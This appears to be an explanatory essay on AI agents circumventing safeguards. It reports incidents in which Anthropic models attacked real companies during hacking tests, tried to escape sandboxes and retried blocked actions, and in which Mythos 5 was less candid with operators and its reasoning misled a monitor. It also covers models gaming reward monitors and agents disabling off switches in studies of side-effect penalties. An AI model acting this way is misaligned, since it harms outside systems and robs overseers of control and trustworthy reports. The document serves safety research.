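In the July account, Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better, partly because the research model had stopped by itself, but the reruns suggest that it stopped by luck. The account also left out the incident with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's first search had missed.

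Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task. The evidence that the models had no other goals is fairly good, since they kept looking for the flag and some tried to stop. The evidence that they did not try to evade oversight is a little weaker, because Mythos 5 admitted more when it thought the operators would not read its answer. Its statements to operators were therefore not fully candid, though this is far from hiding its actions.

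These are a developer's conclusions about its own models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees. METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents by early December 2026.

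### A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have detected the attacks. One monitor reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, commands and results, it flagged about 50%.

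This looks like incidental circumvention. The reasoning that Mythos 5 used to justify continuing also persuaded the monitor, but Anthropic found no sign that the model had written it for that purpose. Researchers could test this further by telling the model that no monitor would read its reasoning and seeing whether the reasoning changed.

Removing the reasoning would not help in every case. The same monitor caught the research model only because the model eventually noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. The model's commands and their results were not enough to raise an alarm.

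A different monitor, part of Anthropic's coding agent, checks actions before they run. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that model's actions looked like a normal exercise. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, much as one would expect from Arbital's "nearest unblocked strategy". Its changes were simple, and Anthropic expects the monitor would usually have stopped it.

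### Seven runs in 481 million, or four in five

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts, which included training tasks and tests unrelated to hacking, could not have contained such an incident. In a simulated version of the exercise, by contrast, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.

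| What Anthropic counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven runs in four incidents | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| The same seven runs | 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan flagged, mainly for signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| The six runs found in July | 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which internet access was possible | 1 in 23,500 |
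| Simulated runs with a severely harmful action | 150 runs with no permitted solution | 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5, 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 |

Even the 141,006 runs include many in which the model had no internet access or could reach its intended target, so the rate for real exercises with an open connection and no solution must be much higher than one in 23,500. It could still be far below 82%, because the simulation not only removed the permitted route from every run, as in the worked count of plans, but also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in normal use.

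The simulation's rates also combine several kinds of harm, including faking an identity and deceiving a person, so they don't measure the circumvention of any one safeguard. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first said, correctly, that its environment was simulated. If clumsy details gave the simulation away, the rates may overstate how often the models would act this way on real systems.

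Anthropic emphasises that its two newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was an outlier on this test, so it is a low standard for comparison. The newer models did no better than Opus 4.7, which scored 22% in the simulation and had still attacked a real company.

A second set of simulations is closer to what happened at OpenAI. The models had coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox:

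| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to get out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank very differently in the two columns. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to attack the barrier but caused severe harm less often than most of the others. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. The scenarios differ in other ways, and Anthropic warns against fine-grained comparisons between models. Still, a developer who tested only whether a model breaks out of a sandbox would learn little about what the model does when somebody has left the sandbox open.

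## Which remedies act on which kind

Researchers began trying to limit side effects years before any AI agent could break out of a sandbox. Most of this work concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The usual approach was to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent changed its surroundings too much. Unlike constraints against disturbing specific things, this did not require anyone to list everything worth protecting. Such a penalty can prevent incidental circumvention of a safeguard but does little about targeted circumvention.

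### Penalties for closing off options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured a side effect by how many situations the agent could no longer bring about. Their measure compares the current state, s, with a baseline state, s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

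R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. The agent loses β × d points, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose we describe the example server by four facts, which give 16 possible states: whether the log's old records, the temporary files and the disk images each exist, and whether the guard is on. The agent can switch the guard back on, but it can't recover deleted files. Plan A deletes the records and the temporary files, which puts 12 of the 16 states out of reach, so d is 0.75. If the agent spares the log's subfolder, it deletes only the temporary files and d is 0.5. With β at 0.1, plan A is worth 0.905 and sparing the subfolder is worth 0.92, so the agent spares it.

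Plan B also has a d of 0.5, because the images are gone. It is still worth 0.92, far more than doing nothing. Switching off the guard adds nothing to the penalty because the agent can easily reverse it. Some newer protections for language-model agents probably share this weakness. *POLAR*, one of the systems surveyed in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A rule like that might stop either deletion, but there is no obvious reason it would stop the command that switches off the guard.

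The penalty prevents plan A only if the agent knows that the deletion will destroy the log's records. Otherwise it calculates the same penalty for both plans and chooses plan A, which takes one fewer command. Krakovna and colleagues also acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical outside tiny simulated worlds. A server described by 100 such facts would have more than 10³⁰ states.

### Penalties for gaining abilities

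Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and measures how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent can expect on extra goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises:

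R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward and λ sets the penalty's strength. The extra goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in small simulated worlds. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that actions that damage one goal tend to affect many others.

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Avoiding shutdown counts as a gain because the agent keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave an off switch working. Turner and colleagues tested this with an agent that would be shut down unless it disabled a switch within two steps. The agent disabled the switch when it had no penalty and when it had the relative reachability penalty. It left the switch alone when it used attainable utility preservation and planned several steps ahead.

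A version that did not plan ahead still disabled the switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and because it could still disable the switch after waiting, the measured difference was small. Only a λ above 1 stopped it, but a λ that high kept the agent from reaching its goal in the other tests.

Planning ahead would not solve the same problem for the deletion guard. If the agent waits, nobody shuts it down, and it can still disable the guard later. Disabling the guard now saves only one command on any extra goal that involves deleting the images. The penalty can therefore protect an off switch that is about to be used, but it gives very little protection to a guard that the agent can disable at any time.

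### When the penalty becomes an obstacle

An agent may reduce a penalty without reducing the harm. Krakovna and colleagues imagined an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, an intact vase counts as a change, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive.

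A similar problem arises when another system decides whether to apply the penalty, because the agent can avoid it either by behaving well or by making its bad behaviour harder to detect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes models that lost reward whenever a monitor flagged them for cheating during training. They consistently learned to cheat anyway, in ways that made the monitor less accurate. Less accurate simulated monitors worked better if their errors were uncorrelated, probably because the model then had no pattern to exploit. The penalty had made the monitor an obstacle, so this evasion is closer to targeted circumvention than to incidental circumvention.

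Fixed rules are harder to fool. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to carry out tasks at a command line and penalised specific destructive commands. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive ones rose from about 4 to 13. The model completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the experiment is weak evidence about more capable agents. Li and Shi also found that agents learned to do nothing when they were penalised without being rewarded for the task. They warn that agents would game a learned judge if it replaced the rules.

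On the example server, one rule could penalise deleting the log's folder and another could penalise switching off the guard. Explicit rules can therefore address both plans, but they cover only the commands that somebody thought to include. An agent that stopped the guard's process instead would avoid the penalty.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents without retraining them. Weaker models score each action the agent proposes and a cautious default, and the penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. The system strengthens the penalty after a harmful action and relaxes it after a harmless one. With a target of 5% harmful actions, one harmful action strengthens the penalty as much as 19 harmless ones relax it.

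They tested this on 300 programming tasks, with a coding agent that had secret instructions to insert a security flaw in about half of them:

| How the system chose the agent's code | Code with an inserted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough version | 55% | 29% |
| With the penalty, aiming for 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 12% |

The penalty met its target, but it removed most of the benefit of using the more thorough code. The method would also work better on plan B than on plan A, because the system can strengthen the penalty only after it detects the harm, and a reviewing model could more easily recognise the command that switches off the guard.

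### Removing the reward for defeating a safeguard

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, took a different approach. They wanted an agent to have no reason to influence certain variables, such as a user's political beliefs, even if doing so would help with its task. The agent therefore scores each action as if the protected variable, Z, were unaffected by it:

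value of action a = U(a, with Z fixed at the value it has under a default action)

U is the agent's utility, and the default action could be doing nothing. In a causal diagram, this removes every path from the agent's decision to Z. The agent then has no instrumental control incentive on Z, by the graphical criterion for such incentives.

On the example server, the guard stays on if the agent does nothing. The agent therefore evaluates plan B as if the guard were still on when it tried to delete the images. The deletion would fail, so the agent would lose 0.03 points and achieve nothing. If the log is the protected variable, the agent evaluates plan A as if the log kept running. Plan A's value does not change, because the log never contributed to it.

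| Plan | No remedy | Relative reachability penalty (β = 0.1) | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the scratch folder | 0.98 | 0.905 | 0.98 |
| Delete the folder but spare the log | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| B: switch off the guard and delete the images | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.03 |

The two remedies are almost complementary. The penalty leads the agent to spare the log, but plan B remains worthwhile. The path-specific objective makes plan B pointless but still leaves plan A as the best option.

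Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no incentive to control a variable can still change it as a side effect. Their method, the path-specific objective, is safe only if the variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They showed this problem in a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

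The method also doesn't stop an agent from taking advantage of a safeguard that has already failed. In another test, an agent could take a long path to an ice cream or push a person into a river to clear a shorter one. It took the long path, but when it sometimes acted at random and pushed the person in by accident, it used the shorter one. An agent trained this way might leave a sandbox's network barrier alone but still use, as Anthropic's models did, an internet connection that somebody had left open.

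Designers must also decide which variables to protect. If they protect the guard's on/off setting but forget its list of protected files, the agent can still gain by editing the list. They must then estimate what would have happened to the protected variables under the default action, and over several steps they usually can't learn this from experiments alone.

### Not searching for a way past

Yudkowsky's advice that safety measures should not create a conflict with the AI is part of a broader idea, the non-adversarial principle. Designers should not run a search for ways to defeat a safeguard and then rely on the search failing. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches, which we can apply to the deletion guard:

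| Approach | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Direction | It can think about the guard freely because it wants the guard to work |
| Limitation | It does not think about ways to change the guard |
| Opposition | It looks for a way past the guard, and the administrator tries to make sure there isn't one |

Arbital recommends opposition only as a fallback. The principle addresses plan B at its source, because the agent would never look for a way to switch off the guard. It would not affect plan A, which doesn't involve looking for a way past the log.

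The principle is hard to follow with an agent that searches widely for ways to complete its task. A search that finds files to delete can also find that the guard must be off. A designer could forbid the subgoal "guard off", but the agent might encounter the guard only as an error message or a delay, as the AI in Soares's story does. OpenAI's agents began by looking for ways to solve their tests, which led them to look for a way out of the sandbox.

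An off switch places several requirements on an AI's goals, according to Arbital. The AI must want the switch to exist and to reflect its operators' decisions. It must not try to influence those decisions or want pressing the switch to do anything except shut it down in an orderly way.

### Ignoring a safeguard or protecting it

Keeping an agent from thinking about its safeguards seems easier than giving it the right goals concerning them. But an agent that never thinks about the log can't check whether deleting a folder will break logging. Preventing targeted circumvention in this way could therefore make incidental circumvention more likely.

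Yudkowsky pointed out a similar problem with AI systems that rewrite their own code. A system that is indifferent to one of its safety features would tend to leave it out of the next version. An ordinary coding agent could make the same mistake by removing the lines that write to an audit log when asked to simplify a program.

One reply is that an agent can think about a safeguard in order to protect it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that notices a damaged off switch, reports it and, if nobody responds, tries to repair it. He warned that the AI might substitute its own idea of what the switch should do. An AI that cared too much about staying inside a box might build another AI outside the box to keep it in. He therefore thought designers should usually aim for an AI that leaves its safeguards alone, with an exception for safety features in code it might rewrite.

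A penalty meant to protect a log can also lead the agent to interfere with people. Suppose the agent on the example server counts a broken log as a loss of 0.5 points, whoever broke it. That is more than enough to make it spare the log's subfolder, but it could also justify using up to 50 commands to prevent the administrator from stopping the log for maintenance. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated sushi restaurant. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it.

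If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the agent is penalized for a broken log only if its own action breaks it. It then has a reason to spare the log but no reason to stop the administrator from disabling it. It also has no reason to report a log that somebody else broke, so an operator who wants reports would need to ask for them separately. For ordinary safeguards, the most sensible compromise seems to be an agent that can locate them, avoids damaging them and reports problems, but leaves repairs to people.

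### Separate components and permitted routes

An administrator can also prevent much of the damage without changing the agent's goals. Moving the log's records to another disk helps with plan A, and giving the agent a permitted way to free space helps with plan B. But if the administrator suggests the scratch folder without first moving the records, the agent could end up following plan A. The permitted option can also be to report that the job is impossible, as with the reporting tool that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested.

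Some evidence suggests that linked components make side effects more common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks and found changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 9.4% when the item the agent had to change stood mostly alone, 22.1% when it was part of something larger, such as a series of meetings, and 21.0% when related items were spread across several tools. The study did not establish that the links caused the difference, and most of the unauthorised changes did not involve safeguards.

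Telling agents to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. Confirmation could help with plan A if whoever approves the deletion knows where the log is. It could also help with plan B, but a slow approval process makes the permitted route less attractive and gives the agent another obstacle to get around.

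### What Anthropic changed

After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and added a monitor. The monitor watches for escape attempts and, in case a barrier has already failed, for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Arbital's terms, these measures are all forms of opposition.

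Other changes reduce the agent's reasons to look for a way around safeguards. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when an exercise can't be. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. That instruction still applies if the agent turns out to have internet access.

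Testers should also have the model try to break out of its sandbox before the real test begins, ideally inside a second sandbox and without internet access. Designers are normally supposed to avoid running such a search, but this one doesn't seem to violate the non-adversarial principle, because the testers want it to find any weakness and tell the model to stop and report what it finds. The model might still find a weakness and not report it, so humans need to supervise it closely.

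Anthropic also changed its training by building a version of the new monitor for reinforcement learning, modified to avoid rewarding models for evading the monitor. In April, before the incidents, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. To test the effects of such flaws, it later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It did not behave as badly before that training, which is good evidence that flawed training can encourage targeted circumvention.

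Few of these measures address incidental circumvention. The closest is probably retiring some shared internal services, part of a security effort that began in April. Monitoring might catch some accidents. Anthropic advises testers to monitor the model's thinking, but it later found that Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's own monitors.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, in which Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and had used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Sealing a sandbox would not prevent this behaviour in work that needs internet access. An operator could instead tell the agent why the limit exists and give it a way to request a blocked page.
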